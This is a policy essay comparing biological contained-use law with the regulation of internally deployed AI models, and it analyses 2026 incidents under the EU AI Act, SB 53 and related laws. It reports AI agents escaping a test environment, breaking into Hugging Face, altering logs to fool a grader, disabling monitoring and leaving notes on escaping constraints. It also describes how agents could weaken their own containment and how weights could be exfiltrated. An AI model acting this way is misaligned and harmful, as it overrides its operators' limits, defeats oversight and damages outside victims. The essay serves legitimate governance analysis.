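Kwon and Casper argue that this creates a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes jurisdiction before it demands information, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. Jurisdiction over an internal model may depend on how much computation went into training it, what it can do and how staff use it. The developer has those facts, and the regulator can't compel disclosure until it has established jurisdiction. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for instance, the Department of Energy could demand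 materials only from developers it already knew were covered. Kwon and Casper think a company could violate its duty to take part for years unless a whistleblower came forward or the company released the model.

The circularity is less severe for famous companies. Regulators know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, and New York will have its register of large developers, but a regulator still won't know what to ask about a model it hasn't heard of. The problem is worst with a well-funded laboratory that has never released anything.

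Asking a company for information after an incident can also produce incomplete answers. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led a demand that Anthropic provide information about security incidents during its model evaluations. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which models and time period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or which internal systems a compromised model could have reached. California receives regular summaries without having to ask, but according to Transformer, a single AI science adviser at the Office of Emergency Services is responsible for reviewing them.

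## Where does the comparison with physical containment fail for software?

The biotechnology laws that reduce duties for contained use all require measures that restrict the organism, whereas rules that treat internal AI use more lightly mostly depend on who the users are. A developer could defend such rules by arguing that its servers and access controls do the same job as a laboratory's walls. The comparison has some basis. Stix and colleagues looked at safety-critical industries from nuclear reactors to medical devices and gave most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they judged closest to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread.

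### What makes a laboratory barrier usable in law

A legislature can set lighter duties for something that is contained only if a regulator can tell whether it is contained. Five features of laboratories make this fairly easy.

| Feature | In a laboratory | What it lets a regulator do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object | The organism is in a flask, a freezer or an animal | Establish where it is and who is responsible for it |
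| Few exits | Air, liquid waste, solid waste, people and what they carry | Require a measure for each exit |
| Fixed barrier | No organism can redesign a filter or rewrite a waste procedure | Approve a barrier and expect to find the same one at the next inspection |
| Inspectable equipment | Filters, pressure gauges and drains | Test the barrier directly, even when knowledge of the organism is incomplete |
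| Means of destruction | Heat and chemicals | Order the user to end the hazard |

### How often laboratory containment fails

AI companies should be compared with real laboratories, which sometimes leak. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infections from laboratory work, eight of them fatal, found in journals, databases and media reports. It also lists 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which got past the laboratory's outer barrier. The largest escape, in 2019, came from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, that had reportedly used expired disinfectant. It led to 10,528 infections with brucellosis, a bacterial disease.

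Human error caused most of these failures. Breaches of procedure, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69.3% of the infections. The review attributes ten of the 16 escapes to procedural failures and only one, at Pirbright in England, to an engineering failure. It gives no cause for the other five.

Strict containment didn't prevent every failure. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing, exposing 747 people and infecting 11. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* traces an earlier SARS case in Taiwan to a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level.

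These figures don't give a failure rate, because the review relied on public reports and didn't count the laboratories that had no accidents. A single salmonella outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories accounts for 109 of the 309 infections. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024 but still describes most causes as unknown or under-reported.

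Mandatory reporting gives a better idea of the rate. Canadian laboratories reported 40 confirmed exposures in 2022, or 3.8 per 100 active licences, and only two led to suspected infections (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*). *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which caused a death or spread further. Most lapses therefore seem to do little harm, although exceptions can be as bad as Lanzhou. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be California's planned annual report on critical safety incidents, though its reporting threshold will be much higher.

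### The leaking drains at Pirbright

The drains at Pirbright were legally part of the site's Category 4 containment, but they leaked. A public laboratory on the site, the Institute for Animal Health, used small amounts of live foot-and-mouth virus for research. Next door, the vaccine company Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres. Both disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through the drains to a shared treatment plant. Government inspectors counted the drains as containment because they knew that live virus might survive the first disinfection.

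In August 2007 cattle on a nearby farm caught a strain of foot-and-mouth disease that the site had been using. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes cracked drain pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. It concludes that the virus probably leaked into the soil, and that construction vehicles then carried contaminated soil along a road past the farm. Spratt's *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) also considers the drains the most likely source, but cautions that experimental evidence was lacking and that the cause might never be established.

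The 2007 foot and mouth outbreak reached eight infected premises (Anderson 2008, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*). The chief veterinary officer declared it over on 8 September, but a laboratory confirmed another case four days later. The last case came on 30 September.

Spratt's findings about the organisations are as useful as those about the pipes. The institute, Merial and the responsible government department, Defra, had discussed replacing the drains for years without finding the money. Defra licensed and inspected the site while funding about 65% of the institute's work there. Merial's site director agreed that the company's waste probably contained live virus, but the institute's safety officer apparently didn't know this. Anderson's review blamed "a creeping degradation of standards", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities*. The UK government made the Health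 and Safety Executive responsible for inspecting Pirbright from April 2008.

In November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial let the virus into the drains again. Merial was able to operate by then only because the drains had been improved, and this time they contained the virus.

### A model is easy to copy and hard to account for

Organisms and software can both be replicated, but a virus needs living cells to multiply and changes as it spreads. Scientists at Pirbright identified the escaped strain from its genetic sequence within 24 hours, then used small mutations to trace it from farm to farm. A copy of a model's weights is exact and can do everything the original can. The original stays where it was, and there is no sick animal to reveal that a copy exists.

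Like a pathogen, a stolen model needs something like a host, because frontier models run on expensive specialised chips. The need for these chips limits who can use a copy, but almost anyone with enough disk space can store one.

Storage also complicates destruction. A company can delete a file as completely as an autoclave kills a bacterium, but it has to find every copy, including backups and versions that staff have fine-tuned for their own projects. Laboratories also lose track of samples or fail to destroy them. Blacksell and colleagues describe how the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage during a laboratory move in 2014. In 2015, a military laboratory shipped live anthrax after a process meant to kill it had failed.

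After the Pirbright escape, the government banned livestock movements and culled infected herds, and the last case came within two months. A developer has few options once a copy of its model is outside, because it has no equivalent way to eliminate a file on someone else's computer.

### More exits, and a system that can search for them

The investigators at Pirbright had to consider four main routes (waste water, solid waste, air, and the movement of people and vehicles) and finished within four weeks. An internal coding agent may have hundreds of connections, because it has to read the company's code, install outside software, run programs and often use the internet. Removing all of these connections would make the agent much safer but nearly useless for coding.

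The number of exits matters even if the company guards each one well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure that year is then about 0.5% for a laboratory with five exits and about 39% for an AI system with 500.

The assumption of independence probably makes the AI system look safer than it is. A virus leaks wherever the pipe happens to be cracked, but a goal-directed AI system that meets an obstacle can try another route and learn from the attempt, so containment depends far more on the weakest exit than on the average one. The system may only be trying to finish a task, not to escape, as when OpenAI's models cheated on a test in July 2026 by breaking into Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues are especially concerned about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues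 goals that its developers didn't intend. A scheming system might also hide its attempts.

Evolution is also a kind of search. For example, natural selection can favour microbes that survive a weak disinfectant. But it works over generations on whatever variants arise, and microbes can't study the design of the building that contains them.

### When the system helps to write its own barrier

The barrier around an AI system is largely software (permissions, monitoring programs and network settings), and writing software is one of the main jobs companies give these systems. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, some of that code may govern what Claude can reach. Transformer points out that internal models also increasingly monitor the development of their successors. It cites a Reuters report that one OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could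 escape the company's internal constraints.

The barrier could also weaken by accident. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program that keeps failing. The agent finds that a permission setting is blocking the program and loosens it. The program now works, so a busy reviewer approves the change without noticing that it also created a way through the barrier.

Software containment is harder to inspect than physical containment because a company can change its software settings several times a day, whereas a laboratory filter tested today will probably work the same way next month. Software does have the advantage that a computer can log every connection and every file a system opens, while nobody can log the movements of individual microbes. But the logs help only if the system can't alter them and someone with authority reads them.

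A company could prevent the system from accessing the barrier's code and logs and require people to approve every change. That would slow its engineers down but restore much of the protection a fixed barrier provides.

Inspectors also need some idea of what they are containing. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the American select agent programme, which covers research on certain pathogens and toxins because merely handling them is risky. By 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, a substantial number when only about 300 organisations were registered. But its list covers only pathogens already known to be dangerous. It leaves out those that someone might engineer, and experts disagree about how dangerous those would be. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think AI risks are similarly uncertain. Even with full access to both, an inspector would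 therefore know less about a new frontier model than about anthrax.

### Harm that needs no escape

An AI system can also do harm without any leak, because its outputs are meant to leave containment. Staff run its code, act on its research suggestions and train new models with its help. A vaccine plant also sends out a product, but it can kill the virus and test that it is dead before shipping the vaccine. No comparable treatment makes code harmless while keeping it useful. People can review the code, but agents may produce more than anyone has time to read carefully.

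Harm can also occur entirely inside the company, for example if a model sabotages research there. Laboratories have internal harms too, and most of the infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review began with someone at work. But an infected technician usually develops symptoms, whereas a false result may influence the design of the next model before anyone questions it.

Stix and colleagues describe a larger danger. A company whose AI systems rapidly improve its own research could accumulate economic and other power without outsiders noticing, and this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. The scenario is speculative, but it doesn't require a containment failure, because the systems could stay inside the company and do what its managers wanted.

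### Theft and misuse

Containment has to guard against people as well as escaping organisms. The *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills (2008) cites the World Health Organization's distinction between biosafety, which prevents accidental exposure and release, and biosecurity, which prevents theft, misuse and intentional release. The contained-use laws are mainly about biosafety.

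Laboratories have not solved the problem of theft. Spratt concluded that a determined worker could remove small amounts of virus from Pirbright, and that such theft is hard to prevent at any Category 4 facility. The Health and Safety Executive found no evidence that malicious staff had breached the site's biosecurity.

Stolen weights are more immediately useful than a stolen vial of virus, because a thief needs skill to keep a virus viable and grow more of it, while copied weights are already a finished product. If the copy is a helpful-only version, it won't refuse harmful requests. Transformer describes several ways weights could leave a company: an employee might get a model to send its weights to a foreign government, outsiders might exploit poor security, or a model might copy itself to an outside server. An employee could also misuse a model without removing it, for example by disabling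 its safety filters and using it to carry out a cyberattack.

A model's size gives its developer some protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights take up one terabyte and the company lets only ten gigabytes of data a day leave the servers that hold them. Copying the whole model over the network would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a hard drive, so the company would also need locked rooms and searches, much as a laboratory does.

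Duties that begin when a model is released may never apply to a stolen model, which has outside users even though its developer never released it. The public could then face much of the risk of a release without any of the safeguards that normally come with one.

### Where the comparison holds

A model on a computer in a locked room with no network connection is contained much like a virus in a flask, because it is on a physical device with few exits and an inspector can check them all. This arrangement could suit a test of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, but it would work poorly for everyday coding. Even a milder restriction can sharply reduce a model's use, as happened when OpenAI moved Astra to higher-security environments.

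Limits on access can also be applied to software. The select agent programme requires organisations to register, undergo FBI background checks and accept inspections, often unannounced. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to the most advanced internal systems, based on what each employee needs and possibly on security clearance.

AI companies can also match their precautions to the danger, as laboratories do. In Blacksell and colleagues' review, 251 of the 309 infections involved pathogens in the second-lowest of four risk groups, and only three involved pathogens in the highest. Stricter precautions may explain part of the difference, but far fewer people work with the most dangerous pathogens, so we can't tell from these figures how much the precautions helped.

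A second barrier is worthwhile because the first may fail, as Merial's valve did. Training also matters, since most laboratory infections result from procedural mistakes. Some of the AI industry's lapses seem to be similar mistakes, such as the misapplied setting that turned off filters for Anthropic's contractors.

### How Anthropic borrowed biosafety levels

Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of its organisms. In September 2023 Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on them, as the core of a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version of the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

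Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covered training, it applied before release, even if a model was never released. In this respect the policy was closer to the EU's contained-use directive than most AI laws are. The analogy with biological containment is weakest on knowledge of the hazard, since biologists could assign containment levels to organisms they had studied for decades, while Anthropic had to plan for models that nobody had built.

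Anthropic replaced the policy with Version 3.0 in February 2026 to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, covers recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The AI Safety Levels now appear in an appendix of notes. Anthropic has therefore kept the levels but no longer seems to organise the policy around them.

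Relying on a risk report instead of fixed levels makes Anthropic's policy less like a biosafety manual. An outside reviewer can check whether the company has taken the measures a fixed level requires, but has to judge whether the argument in a risk report is sound. Risk reports may suit models whose dangers are poorly understood, but they demand more expertise and independence from the reviewer. According to Anthropic, a change made in April 2026 lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. A select agent laboratory, by contrast, has to accept government inspectors.

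GovAI defends the new version, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. Their reactions matter because 11 of them have adopted similar frameworks, which GovAI also regards as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But the two state laws don't prescribe fixed levels.

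### Which differences defeat the legal category?

If a company had a perfect barrier around an internal AI system, so that nothing left except the work that staff chose to use, it would no longer matter that the system could be stolen, that copies could be forgotten, that there were many exits, or that the system could search for exits and rewrite its own restrictions. These differences require better barriers, but they don't make containment useless as a legal category. The law should define containment so that more capable systems need stronger barriers, and so that an approval doesn't last for years when the software changes every day.

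Containing an internal AI system would still leave the harm from its outputs and from corrupted research. Contained-use law can lower the duties for using a harmless or well-contained organism because the danger comes from contact with it. Much of the danger from an internal AI system comes from relying on its work, which is the company's reason for running it. Internal use therefore can't count as contained use merely because the users are employees.

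The category could still fit some narrower cases. If researchers test a model on an isolated machine, study its answers and then discard them, the model is contained in nearly the same sense as a laboratory organism, but a coding agent that can change the company's software isn't contained in that sense, even if only three people use it.

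## How would these rules have applied to the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment that the company had tried to isolate from the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed other cases in which their models did things staff hadn't authorised. No deaths or injuries are known, but the incidents show how AI laws treat real harm from internal use.

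### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. Its technical report of 26 August describes one as an internal-only research model that a few staff used and OpenAI never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI ran it for this test with reduced safeguards and without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

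Agents running these models reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal software service. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. They copied four private code repositories, obtained credentials and read some private data. They also misused a customer's account at an unnamed storage provider and another customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

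The internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role and carried out the main chain of the attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied rows from a private dataset.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made this public on 21 July.

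OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its settings and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

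### The GitHub post, Anthropic's tests and later disclosures

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model, the one known for its mathematics, had ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private. Transformer reports that the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The task involved a benchmark, but staff also used the model for their own work. OpenAI withdrew it, improved its safeguards and later redeployed it internally. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have been harmed, but the company apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose the incident.

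Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed the production systems of outside organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords or pages that required no login. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The tests dated back to April, so the two named models may not yet have been released when some of the tests ran.

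More cases emerged in September. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German site for software developers, by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents used the site as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. They were allowed to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. OpenAI also disclosed unexpected activity on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

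By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data for more cases and expected this might take months (Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026)).

### Were the models covered before July?

The following table applies four laws to the Hugging Face incident, treating the two that were not in force as if they had been. Deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The answers on coverage and reporting are legal judgements that no court has confirmed.

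| Law | In force in July 2026? | Internal-only model covered beforehand? | Break-in reportable? | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but enforcement powers began on 2 August | Uncertain | Probably | AI Office; without undue delay, or by 25 July under the Code of Practice |
| SB 53, California | Yes | Very probably | Arguable; the state says no | Office of Emergency Services; 4 August |
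| RAISE Act, New York | No, from 1 January 2027 | Very probably, if OpenAI developed or ran it in New York | Arguable, on the same definition | Office in the Department of Financial Services; 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | No, a bill | Very probably | Probably | Department of Commerce; apparently 23 July |

SB 53 almost certainly covered OpenAI as a large developer. It probably also covered the internal-only model, because coverage depends on training computation and that model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the duty to review safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally may not have applied to a model that only a few people used. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap.

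In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models applied to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had placed it on the Union market by July. Running it with fewer safeguards probably didn't make it a different model. The internal-only model is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that the Act excludes a model used solely for research, or that it was testing the model before release, which Article 2(8) exempts. Hardwareluxx reports that experts say the Act doesn't apply to such tests, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

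According to Hardwareluxx's summary of a Euronews report, a Commission official took a different view, saying that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That would let the AI Office respond to an escape, but if the Act applied only once the model had escaped, it wouldn't have required the developer to prevent the escape.

### Was the break-in reportable?

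Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, has four branches:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
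- infringement of Union law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Injury is therefore enough to meet the definition, but it isn't required. The break-in might count as serious harm to property, or as an infringement of fundamental rights if the private data included personal information. DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition has no exception for evaluations, though the exemption for testing could have the same effect.

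The Code of Practice is easier to apply because it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to METR. OpenAI had notified the Commission by 23 July (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Bastians and Herbosch's view that the Act required this report is easier to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the internal-only model had carried out the break-in alone, the question of whether the Act covers such models would arise again.

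The American state laws use a narrower definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury after a loss of control, so they don't fit the Hugging Face case. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

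When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report provides evidence that they had. Models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. OpenAI found little sign that models tried to deceive human reviewers, and the attempts it saw to alter logs failed. The statute refers to using deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which doesn't obviously require success. But OpenAI could argue that an automated grader is neither a control nor a monitor.

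The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't excuse OpenAI from reporting. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure cyber skills.

Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to prove, because the break-in caused limited financial damage and fell far short of killing dozens of people. The opposing argument is that SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control among the routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a small attack demonstrates a materially higher risk of a very large one.

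On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Mission Local). OpenAI published its evidence of deception 16 days later, so unless the company had already shared that evidence privately, the office hadn't seen the best argument that the hack was reportable.

If the incident qualified, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days would have run from 20 July to 4 August. If the agents' takeover of the internal service was itself a critical safety incident, the report was due by 20 July, because OpenAI had discovered the takeover by 5 July.

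The RAISE Act's shorter deadline wouldn't make the incident any more clearly reportable. Illinois will use the same definition and deadline from 2027, and reports will go to its emergency management agency and attorney general.

The FRONTIER Act would make a bigger difference. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, and its exception for evaluations applies only to deception. The break-in would probably qualify. The agents had been acting outside OpenAI's network for over a week, though OpenAI might argue that it never lost control because it shut them down soon after noticing them. Reports would go to an Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). The House referred the bill to committee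 on 23 July.

The GitHub post would be harder to report under SB 53 because it injured nobody and there is less evidence of deception or catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's category for loss of control might cover both the post and Anthropic's three cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico as reporting that none of the incidents disclosed that summer triggered California's law.

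### What regulators did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, and sued on 16 November. He said in the press release about the subpoena that companies must ensure their models don't carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service" (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

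California's suit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims rest on general laws, so the case doesn't depend on whether the break-in was reportable under SB 53. Attorney General Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem and that it has been open about its own investigation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

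The suit gives California a way to act against OpenAI, but only months after the harm. A reporting duty that applied to the May or June warnings could have involved the state before Hugging Face became a victim. OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web.

The European Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, after finding their voluntary answers inadequate. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, calls this an investigation and notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The October reports mention no finding of a breach and no sanction.

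OpenAI's conduct suggests that the threshold for reporting is unclear. The company filed an incident report about the German wiki but not about the later "RubyGems" case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with the company.

American federal authorities have relied on existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over dangers to consumers, while Iowa's attorney general leads 15 states in seeking information about the Hugging Face hack (CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). By mid-October Congress had not passed an AI law. Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing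 or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The harm to Hugging Face appears to have been far smaller, although the test would depend on what the model might do next.

### Did "internal" mean contained?

These incidents can be interpreted as configuration errors. Anthropic's three cases support this interpretation, because the tests should have had no internet connection and the models exploited very basic weaknesses. OpenAI's environment also had correctable faults. Many workloads shared credentials, and staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. The test itself also partly contributed, since its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board.

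OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that ordinary safeguards would have helped a lot. In some cases, models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI tested them with the instructions and software used in customers' versions. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from the company responsible for the incident, and it ran the tests after learning what to look for.

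The other interpretation is that internal deployment is weak evidence that a system is contained. OpenAI had isolated the evaluation, discovered that agents had compromised part of the barrier, and repaired it. Within days, the agents got through again by exploiting an unknown flaw. A checklist of known settings wouldn't have caught that flaw, although a second independent barrier might have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face.

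Problems also occurred outside formal tests. The GitHub model was in internal use, and some of the warnings in May came from training runs. According to California's complaint, as described by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, improving test environments would solve only part of the problem.

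The configuration explanation is strong for Anthropic's cases and weaker for OpenAI's. But even if the companies could have prevented every escape, the models were still internal, so a rule based on the assumption that internal models were safely contained would have been wrong in every case.

### What a few disclosed cases can establish

The incidents show that internal models can harm outsiders before release, but they don't establish how often this happens. In its review, Anthropic found about one breach in every 47,000 test runs, a figure that excludes everyday internal use. Even a low rate offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI's agents did most of their damage in a single series of evaluations.

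The known total depends heavily on how hard companies look for incidents. It rose from one victim in July to more than 100 notified organisations by the end of September, largely because OpenAI was searching its records. In November Bonta referred to "80 known incidents", but one incident can affect several organisations, and the two counts may be based on different standards. A laboratory that has disclosed no incidents may have had none or may not have searched for them.

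The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, was also limited, covering only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the two organisations agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Their findings are therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

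These cases also do not separate the effect of keeping a model internal from the effect of removing its safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, the most active model was unreleased, unusually persistent, running without the usual protections and working on impossible tasks. The cases over-represent cyberattacks, because a company whose servers are attacked may notice and complain. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. If an internal model had quietly distorted research at its own developer, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

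## Would classification by capability work better?

The main alternative to classifying a model by setting is to classify it by what it can do, wherever it runs. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for this approach. American law has long regulated dangerous pathogens this way, and OpenAI's voluntary safety policy partly does the same for AI models.

### Duties that begin with possession

The American select agent rules apply to anyone who possesses a listed pathogen or toxin, even if they only keep it in storage and have no customers. The list in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* has 44 entries, including Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. An organisation needs a certificate of registration to hold, use or transfer any of them.

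A certificate lasts for at most three years and covers one location, named agents and named activities. The organisation needs approval, which may depend on an inspection, before it changes any of these. Everyone with access needs government approval after a security risk assessment. Access includes the ability to get hold of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. A responsible official must be physically present at the site and make sure every registered space is inspected each year.

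Security requirements increase with the danger of the biological agent. The most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, need at least three barriers against intruders. Smallpox needs four, and anyone who works with it unescorted must have a Top Secret clearance.

The exclusions also depend mostly on hazard. A researcher can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, which is far more potent. The health secretary can exclude a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the rules apply again if someone restores its virulence. Products licensed under drug and pesticide laws are generally exempt because those laws already govern their use. The rules therefore cover material in the laboratory but generally not approved products, which is almost the reverse of a release trigger.

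Requiring anyone who possesses a model's weights to register would be practical for unreleased AI models, because the developer holds the weights from the moment training ends and few others do. The rule would work badly once a developer had published the weights, because everyone who downloaded them would need to register.

### Product or process?

Biotechnology regulators have argued for decades over whether to regulate a product based on its characteristics or on the process that made it. The EU's directives apply when someone has used certain techniques to alter an organism's genes. American policy since the 1980s has been based, at least in principle, on the characteristics of the finished product.

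Supporters of process rules argue that new techniques can create unfamiliar hazards, and that it is easier to establish which technique a laboratory used than to predict what an organism will do. Critics reply that conventional breeding and gene editing can produce the same mutation, so regulating one more strictly than the other makes little sense.

In practice, both systems are mixed. Whether the EU's contained-use directive applies depends on the process, but the class it assigns depends largely on hazard. The select agent list covers both natural and modified strains of plague, but it covers hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses only if they result from deliberate manipulation.

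A version of this dispute arises in AI law, where regulators can classify a model by how it was made, using a threshold based on training computation, or by its resulting capabilities, using a threshold based on test results.

### Counting computation

Training computation is easy to estimate before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just above 10²⁵, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk, but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model five times as large, trained on twice as much data, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed both.

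A developer can make this calculation before training begins, and a regulator can compare the result with the chips the developer has bought or rented. Legal duties can therefore start before the model exists, and they don't depend on whether anyone plans to release it.

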